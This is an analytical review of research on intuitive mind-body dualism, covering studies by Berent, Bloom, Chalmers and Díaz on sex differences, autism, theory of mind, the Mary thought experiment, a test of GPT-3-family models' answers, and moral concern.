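Other causes could affect men's and women's answers directly. In many Western countries women are more religious than men, and among adults in 24 countries who were asked about Bill's grandmother, the religious ones drew a sharper line between mental and bodily states. People who know more about the brain should be more willing to say that a copy of someone's brain contains that person's thoughts. Berent's participants were English speakers who had signed up for paid online studies, so they may differ from other people in education and religion.

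Dualism scores also seem to depend on things other than theory of mind. Berent and her colleagues report that dualism is stronger in transgender people and that its strength is linked to gender dysphoria. In their 2026 study, adults who had often injured themselves gave more materialist answers than those who had done so less often, though the two groups did not differ reliably in theory of mind. The groups had only 23 and 24 members, and the researchers call the study exploratory. If such findings hold up, dualist answers may depend partly on how people experience their own bodies.

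Berent acknowledges in the 2023 paper that her results do not establish causation and cannot show whether the difference in theory of mind is inherent to biological sex. She is less cautious in Northeastern University's *Women are more likely to perceive the mind as separate*, where she calls mindreading "a basic psychological mechanism that women are probably born with" and says that it seems to lead to dualism. A better test would be to train some people in theory of mind and others in something else, and see whether the first group's answers about copies and the afterlife change more.

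### Do autistic people have a weaker theory of mind?

The autism study depends on the assumption that autistic people are less able to work out what others think. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, argue that the evidence for this is poor. Many autistic people pass theory-of-mind tests, and many non-autistic children fail them, including those who are deaf or blind or have language impairments. In comparisons of autistic and non-autistic children, vocabulary predicts success on false-belief tasks better than autism does.

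Well-known early findings have also shrunk or disappeared. In one, 21 autistic children did much worse than others at putting pictures in order when the story depended on what a character knew. The difference was 1.71 standard deviations, but four later replication attempts give a pooled difference of 0.04. On a test that asks people to explain why characters in short stories say what they do, the difference fell from 1.70 to 0.23 over more than a dozen replications.

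Gernsbacher and Yergeau go slightly too far in saying that the last figure is compatible with no difference, because they use a 99.9 per cent confidence interval. The usual 95 per cent interval, calculated from their figures, would run from about 0.08 to 0.38. Autistic people may therefore do slightly worse on this test, but the gap is far smaller than psychologists first thought.

Their most damaging evidence is about the tests themselves. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Across 27 samples, scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with scores on the test about explaining what characters say. They also did not correlate significantly with scores on false-belief tasks in samples of 90 and 100 autistic people. Some of the research Berent cites for women's advantage, including a comparison of 57 countries, used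 the Eyes test, while her own stories test beliefs. If the two measure different abilities, an advantage on one gives little reason to expect an advantage on the other.

Berent can reply that she measured understanding of beliefs directly in 2023, so the correlation of 0.24 does not depend on any general claim about men or autistic people. The interpretation of the autism study is easier to challenge, because if autistic adults have little or no general deficit, their answers need another explanation. Perhaps they took the question more literally. The instructions say that the copy preserves every aspect of the body and brain, so anyone who accepts this and knows that thinking depends on the brain should say that the copy has the thoughts.

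The newer study offers only weak support for a link with autism. Berent and colleagues excluded autistic people and gave the other 99 participants a questionnaire about autistic traits. The higher-scoring half gave more materialist answers, mainly about thoughts (p = 0.045). But among the 52 people who had never injured themselves, the effect of copying the body rather than losing it was almost the same for those with more autistic traits (0.97) as for those with fewer (0.94). Most of the overall difference came from participants with a history of self-injury, especially a subgroup of nine.

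### Two networks that suppress each other

In 2013 Anthony Jack and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they solved problems about what someone was thinking and problems about how physical objects work. Each type of problem reduced activity in the regions that the other type engaged, whether people read the problems or watched them on video. This may be one reason it is hard to think of a person as a mind and as a mechanism at the same time.

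This result fits Bloom's view that we have two separate ways of seeing a person better than it fits Berent's account, which requires both systems to respond to the same moving hand. If each system suppresses the other, people will tend to use them one at a time and have fewer chances to notice a contradiction. But the problems in the scanner were about either minds or objects, so the results do not show what happens when a person has to be seen as both.

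The experiment also does not show that suppression leads people to dualism. To connect the two, researchers would need to measure both in the same people and find that those with stronger suppression are more dualist. Even then, the suppression might result from learning, since adults have had decades of practice at treating problems about people differently from problems about machines.

### Can a language model learn to be a dualist?

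If dualism requires an innate theory of mind and an innate understanding of objects, a learner without either should not acquire it. Berent and Sansiveri (2024) tested this in *Davinci the Dualist* with two OpenAI language models, which learned from text and had no built-in knowledge of objects or minds. They call the models GPT-3 and the more capable GPT-3.5, after their model families.

The questions were about a man called John who has one of the 80 traits, such as being able to distinguish right from wrong. The model has to answer yes or no to whether the trait will show up in John's brain scan. Berent and Sansiveri compared how strongly each model favoured "yes" for the two kinds of trait. They tried five wordings, because a model's answer can depend heavily on how a question is phrased. Two of these left out the trait and mentioned only its kind, for example "a thought".

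| What the question mentioned | GPT-3: gap between actions or emotions and thoughts | GPT-3.5: the same gap |
|---|---|---|
| The trait and its kind | 9 points | 82 points |
| Only the kind, as in "a thought" | 6 points | 99 points |
| Only the kind, as in "this thought" | 7 points | 2 points |
| Only the trait, named again in the question | 2 points | 20 points |
| Only the trait, then called "this" | 4 points | 0 points |

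Twenty people who answered the last version showed a gap of 25 points. GPT-3.5 had a much larger gap than GPT-3 in three of the five versions, so the more capable model gave more dualist answers. It did so mostly when the question contained the word "thought". When the question named only the trait, GPT-3.5 leaned towards saying that thoughts would show up, though less strongly than it did for actions and emotions. When the question said "this", it answered no to nearly everything. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 on people's judgements of its answers, so the two models differed in more than ability.

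Saying that a thought would not show up in a brain scan is not clear evidence of dualism either. People often say that scanners cannot read thoughts, and a materialist can agree, because that is a claim about what the machine can do. Berent and Sansiveri reply that people's answers about scans agree with their answers about copied bodies. But they did not ask the models about copied bodies, so we don't know whether the models' answers would agree in the same way.

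When asked whether traits survive death, GPT-3.5 answered no for every trait in every wording, even when instructed to assume that an afterlife exists. People who made that assumption judged thoughts 13 points more likely to survive than actions and emotions, and the gap was still 3 points among people who did not. Berent and Sansiveri suggest that the model had learned two conflicting biases from human texts, one towards dualism and one towards the view that life ends at death. A simpler explanation is that the model gave a fixed answer to this question, so we can't learn from it how the model treats different kinds of trait.

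The study still weakens one of Berent's own arguments. She had doubted that culture alone could teach people to see thoughts as less bodily than emotions, since religions mostly teach only a broad division between body and soul. The model's answers suggest that ordinary writing contains this finer distinction and that a general learner can pick it up. Both models are long superseded, but one successful learner is enough to show that something can be learned. The odd effects of wording, though, may not carry over to newer models.

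The result does not show how dualism began or how children acquire it. The models learned from huge amounts of text by people who may already have been dualists for the reasons Bloom gives. A child hears far less language, and many societies had ideas about souls long before they had writing. Berent and Sansiveri conclude that those who trace dualism to core knowledge now have a heavier burden of proof, which seems right.

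### Why people doubt that knowledge is innate

Berent extends the theory to explain why many people find claims like Spelke's hard to believe. She argues that people think of innate traits as part of the body, but that dualism makes them think of knowledge as separate from the body, so they conclude that knowledge can't be innate. If so, groups that are less dualist should be more willing to accept innate knowledge, and Berent reports that this is true of autistic people and of men.

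The evidence about men comes from an experiment in which 242 people judged whether the same 80 traits were inborn. On the whole, they said that actions and emotions were inborn and that knowledge and beliefs were not. Men said "inborn" more often than women, but the gap was about as large for actions and emotions as for knowledge, whereas the theory would lead us to expect it mainly for knowledge. Also, about three-fifths of the women were psychology students at Berent's university, compared with about a third of the men. The students, unlike the online participants, had just done the two dualism tasks.

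People do doubt that knowledge is innate, whatever the cause. Wang and Feigenson (2019), in *Is Empiricism Innate*, asked 1,188 people about abilities that researchers have found in young infants, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists. In the main survey, American adults thought that these abilities appeared between about one and three years of age, and 77 per cent of their explanations appealed to learning. So did 80 per cent of explanations from Hindus in India, 92 per cent from American children, and even 59 per cent from psychologists, neuroscientists and others who study the mind. People were much readier to accept innate abilities in animals, appealing to learning in 31 per cent of their explanations for other species, compared with 62 per cent for similar abilities in humans.

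A dualist who thinks that only humans have souls might well answer this way, but so might anyone who has noticed how much children are taught. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition*, found the same 77 per cent in Japan and the United States. They also found two connections that do not require dualism. People's explanations were related to how far they thought intelligence can change, and their estimates of when abilities appear were related to whether they believed in evolution or creation.

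Changing how the ability was described gave mixed results. If Berent is right, describing an ability in terms of what the body does should make people more likely to call it innate. Meng and colleagues asked Japanese adults when a child would first reach more for near things than for far ones, instead of when she could tell near from far, and explanations that appealed to learning fell to 48 per cent. But some of Wang and Feigenson's American participants read about when a child's brain first responded differently to different colours, and they still mostly attributed such abilities to learning.

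## What follows for the mind-body problem and for moral concern?

If people find dualism natural, philosophers have to decide how much its appeal should count in its favour. According to a debunking argument, it should count for very little. If people would find dualism compelling whether or not it was true, its appeal is almost no evidence about what minds are.

### What a debunking argument can show

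An observation supports a theory only if we are more likely to make it when the theory is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of people would feel distinct from their bodies if they had souls. If 80 per cent would also feel this way without souls, because of how their minds develop, the feeling is not evidence for or against souls. If only 20 per cent would feel this way without souls, someone who was 50 per cent confident that souls exist should become 80 per cent confident.

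At most, the argument removes a reason for believing in dualism. It does not show that dualism is false, because explaining where a belief comes from does not refute it. On Spelke's account, infants expect hidden objects to go on existing because of a system they did not learn, and that expectation is correct. Animals that were wrong about objects would have lost track of food and predators, so the truth about objects presumably helped to shape the system. But Bloom describes dualism as a by-product, which means that the truth about souls did not shape it in the same way. If he is right, our belief in souls is easier to debunk than our belief in objects.

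The argument doesn't depend on Bloom's account of where dualism comes from. If people learn dualism from religion, they would believe it whether or not it was true, provided that souls had no part in how the religion began. A believer in souls can dispute this, or say that we feel like souls because we are souls and notice it. To answer her, we need independent reasons to think that a brain could produce the feeling by itself.

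Bloom rejects dualism and thinks that neuroscience gives us reasons to do so. He expects the intuition to persist anyway, and compares it to the reaction of a committed moral relativist who sees someone murder a child and still feels that it is wrong. He also doubts that most people will give up dualism even as an explicit belief. We accept that a solid table is mostly empty space, but giving up dualism also means losing the hope of surviving death. He argues that Judaism or Catholicism could do without a literal creation story but not without the immaterial soul. He therefore predicted disputes over neuroscience as heated as those over evolution.

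### Mary sees a red rose

Some philosophers defend a dualism that has little to do with souls. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, David Chalmers (2018) contrasts the "easy" problems of explaining what the brain does, such as learning or remembering, with the hard problem of explaining why experience accompanies brain processes at all. He thinks experience is real and that we cannot reduce it to brain mechanisms.

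Berent (2023), in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, proposes that the hard problem comes partly from the way people think. She concentrates on the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has always lived in a black and white room. When Mary leaves the room and sees a red rose, most readers feel that she gains something new, and Chalmers takes this as a sign that the physical facts leave something out.

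Berent explains the feeling by combining dualism with essentialism:

1. People judge how much a change matters by whether it affects someone's essence.
2. They think of this essence as lying in the body.
3. Seeing colour seems bodily, because we see with our eyes, while knowledge seems airy.
4. Mary's first sight of red therefore seems to transform her in a way that learning about colour did not.

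She tested this by asking adults online to rate, from 1 to 7, how transformative an experience was and how likely it was to show up in a brain scan. She reasons that if people sense that experience is not physical, they should not think a more transformative experience is more likely to show up in the brain, whereas her own account predicts that people will think so.

| People analysed | Experiences compared | More transformative (difference in standard units) | Correlation between the two ratings |
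|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Mary sees red; a billiards champion learns the physics of moving balls | Mary's (1.2) | Mary 0.36; champion 0.60 |
| 57 | Mary sees red; a painter learns the science of colour | Mary's (2.2) | Mary 0.48; painter −0.03 |
| 29 | Mary sees a rose clearly; a rose flashes too briefly for her to notice | Clear view (1.1) | Clear 0.51; flash 0.17 |
| 56 | The same two views of the rose | Clear view (1.2) | Clear 0.63; flash 0.24 |

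In the first two experiments, people also thought Mary's sight of red was more likely to show up in a scan than her earlier knowledge. In the other two, they thought the clear view was more likely to show up than the flash. A fifth experiment with 28 people added two artificial systems that went through changes like Mary's and the champion's. Participants thought only Mary's experience was transformative.

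The results are fairly consistent, but they do little to undermine Chalmers's theory. He expects experience to have a corresponding structure in the brain, so dualists of his kind should agree with materialists that a scan would change when Mary sees red. Only someone who thought that experiences leave no trace in the brain would expect otherwise. Berent acknowledges that she had to add assumptions to Chalmers's theory to get predictions from it, and that those assumptions may be wrong.

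A reviewer of Berent's paper also worried that seeing colour for the first time is simply a more dramatic change than taking a science course. Berent replies that this cannot explain the experiments with the flash, which involved no learning. But a clear view of a rose is also a bigger event than a flash nobody notices, so the worry may apply to those experiments too.

The evidence for a link with dualism comes from the 56 people, who also answered questions about a copied body and the afterlife. Those who found Mary's clear view more transformative were more likely to say that the copy would have a person's actions and emotions (a correlation of 0.32). The correlations with their answers about thoughts in the copy, and about both kinds of trait in the afterlife, were between 0.16 and 0.18 and not reliable. Berent takes this contrast as a sign of dualism, but saying that a copied body would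 have someone's emotions is the materialist answer. The sample is also so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.32 runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.54, so that correlation could easily be no stronger than the others.

Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, argues that we cannot trust such intuitions to show what consciousness is. Philosophers also ask us to imagine zombies, creatures with bodies just like ours but no experience. Berent argues that consciousness seems separate from the body when we think about zombies, but bodily when we think about Mary. Since consciousness is the same in both cases, she concludes that the difference comes from us. But her experiments tested only the case of Mary, and she grants that her explanation of zombies does no better than the dualist one. She also accepts that her results cannot settle what consciousness is. Moreover, inconsistency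 does not make every intuition worthless. A stick looks bent in water and straight out of it, but we can still learn about sticks by looking at them.

### Why pain puzzles people more than belief does

Chalmers's "meta-problem" is the question of why we *think* there is a hard problem of consciousness. A solution should explain our puzzlement without mentioning consciousness, for example by describing how the brain keeps track of its own states. He notes that research on intuitive dualism has mostly been about the self, such as whether it could move to another body or survive death. A reader can accept that Kafka's insect is still the same man without having any view about why pain feels like anything.

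Chalmers tests possible solutions by asking whether they would also make beliefs seem mysterious. You know directly that you believe Paris is in France, and you have no idea what your brain is doing when you believe it, but the belief does not seem hard to explain in the way that pain does. Chalmers uses this against David Armstrong, who compared our sense that experience is not physical to a stage illusion in which a woman looks headless because a cloth hides her head. Armstrong thought that experience similarly seems not to be a brain process because we do not perceive that it is one. Chalmers replies that we do not perceive our beliefs as brain processes either.

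The same test is a serious problem for the idea that intuitive dualism produces the hard problem. In Berent's studies, knowledge and beliefs seem the least bodily of mental states. If this dualism made consciousness puzzling, beliefs should puzzle us more than experiences of colour. Her theory may explain why Mary's first sight of red seems important. But if the sight of red also seems bodily, it is hard to see why people would struggle to explain it in physical terms.

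Chalmers himself suggests that because the visual system has no information about the physics of surfaces, it marks similar surfaces with a simple quality, such as green. When we reflect on our own minds, we may likewise represent the complicated process of seeing as a simple, direct awareness of that quality. We then seem to be acquainted with greenness itself, and nothing about it seems physical. We don't feel acquainted with our beliefs in this way. Chalmers calls this explanation only a start, but it doesn't require separate systems for objects and agents. Bloom could therefore be right about why people believe in souls without having explained why they find experience puzzling.

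According to Chalmers, solving the meta-problem need not debunk consciousness. Our belief that we have experiences could be justified even if we can explain it without referring to any experiences. For comparison, we could explain why people believe in tables by describing only what happens in their brains, but the belief is still justified as long as tables cause those events. In the same way, experience might play a causal role in processes that scientists describe in other terms. Chalmers also thinks that our direct acquaintance with experience justifies our beliefs about it.

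He admits that this leaves some discomfort, because if the explanation would work equally well without experience, we seem lucky to be right. Illusionists conclude that experience, as we ordinarily think of it, does not exist. Chalmers replies that people feel pain, and that this is more obvious than any philosophical theory that implies they do not.

Other philosophers disagree about how much a solution would achieve. *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019) agrees that explaining these intuitions is the key to a satisfactory account of consciousness, but rejects Chalmers's objections to orthodox physicalism. White (2021), in *Thoughts on Chalmers’ “Meta-problem”*, argues that each of the main positions can explain why people report being puzzled, and that we cannot choose between the explanations without already taking a side. White may be right about the final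 choice, but we can still rule out particular explanations, as the comparison with beliefs shows.

### Are most people puzzled?

If the hard problem arises from psychology that everyone shares, ordinary people should feel it too. Díaz tested this with four online surveys in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*. In the first, 58 people read that the feeling of pain always goes with activity in a certain brain region, and that water consists of H2O. 81 per cent agreed that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79 per cent that pain is *just* that activity. They agreed about as readily with the matching statements about water. In a second survey of 64 people, agreement about pain barely varied with how much of the science they had read, though they agreed more about water than about pain.

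Díaz then told 60 people that the question was controversial and that pain is subjective while brain activity is objective. Agreement that brain activity explains pain fell to 47 per cent, and agreement that pain is just brain activity fell to 57 per cent. Some who disagreed said that pain is more than brain activity, but about as many complained that the science was incomplete. In the last survey, of 119 people, those with a lower opinion of the science were more likely to see a gap between pain and the brain. A tendency to reflect, or to attend to one's own feelings, made no reliable difference.

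Díaz concludes that there is probably no hard problem, which is too strong. People may think less of the science because they already think that pain is more than brain activity. Díaz checked for this with a questionnaire, but its items, such as whether it is essential to be in touch with one's emotions, are a poor measure of how well someone knows what pain is like. In the surveys, a large majority did say that pain is brain activity when nobody suggested a difficulty. This is some evidence against Bloom's doubt that people will ever reject dualism explicitly, though a believer can agree with a sentence about pain much more easily than give up the soul. In a survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 56 per cent favoured physicalism about the mind and 27 per cent were against it.

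### Bodies, souls and who matters

Bloom thinks that whether we see a person as a mind or as a body also affects how we treat them. He borrows the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of a moral circle, which contains everyone and everything whose interests matter to us. The circle may include only family and friends, or extend to all humans, fetuses and animals. Bloom argues that we widen it when we attend to someone's mind and narrow it when we see only a body.

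To explain how moral concern widens, Bloom cites experiments in which people who take another person's perspective care more about that person and are more likely to help. He attributes its narrowing to disgust. Following Charles Darwin and the psychologist Paul Rozin, he says that disgust evolved to keep us away from bad meat, and that people can provoke it because they are made of meat too. He claims that every movement to stigmatize a group, such as Jews, black people, gay people, women or the poor, has used disgust, and that people who feel it see members of the group as "soulless bodies" rather than individuals.

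This evidence does not show that dualism is responsible. A materialist can also take someone's perspective, thinking about another person's fear while believing that it is a state of the brain. Disgust might reduce concern by making people want to get away, whatever they think about the victim's mind. To support Bloom's explanation, researchers would have to show that disgust makes people credit a group with less mental life, and that this explains the loss of concern. Some cruelty also seems to require the opposite of what he describes, because someone who sets out to humiliate a prisoner has to think that the prisoner can feel humiliated.

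Research on mind perception, which asks what kinds of mind people attribute to others, supports part of this account. In the studies Berent reviews, people readily attributed experiences to infants, fetuses and animals, but were reluctant to attribute them to robots. They also saw a person in a permanent vegetative state as "more dead than the dead". This fits Bloom's idea if seeing an unresponsive living body draws attention away from the person's mind, while the dead are easier to remember as people. Berent prefers an essentialist explanation, in which someone without experience seems to have lost part of their essence.

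Other findings suggest that people do not think of a mind as something one simply has or lacks, as they might think of a soul. In a 2010 study by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery that Díaz describes, non-philosophers tended to say that a robot could see red but not feel pain. If people think of minds this way, they may not decide whether something deserves moral concern by asking whether it has a soul.

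Berent and Sansiveri cite studies in which people thought that mental disorders linked to the brain last longer and respond less well to treatment, and attached more stigma to them. Trained clinicians also assumed that patients whose disorders had a biological origin would benefit less from psychotherapy. We would expect the stigma if Bloom's claim is right, but it could also come from the belief that a bodily condition is permanent. People can believe that a patient is incurable without overlooking her mind.

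Bloom also thinks that dualism shapes debates about abortion and cloning, even among people who would never mention souls. He says that people who ask scientists when life begins are really asking when a cluster of cells becomes more than a physical thing. If there are no souls, there is no such moment to discover. A materialist can still base moral concern on whether a fetus or an animal can feel pain, a capacity that may develop gradually.
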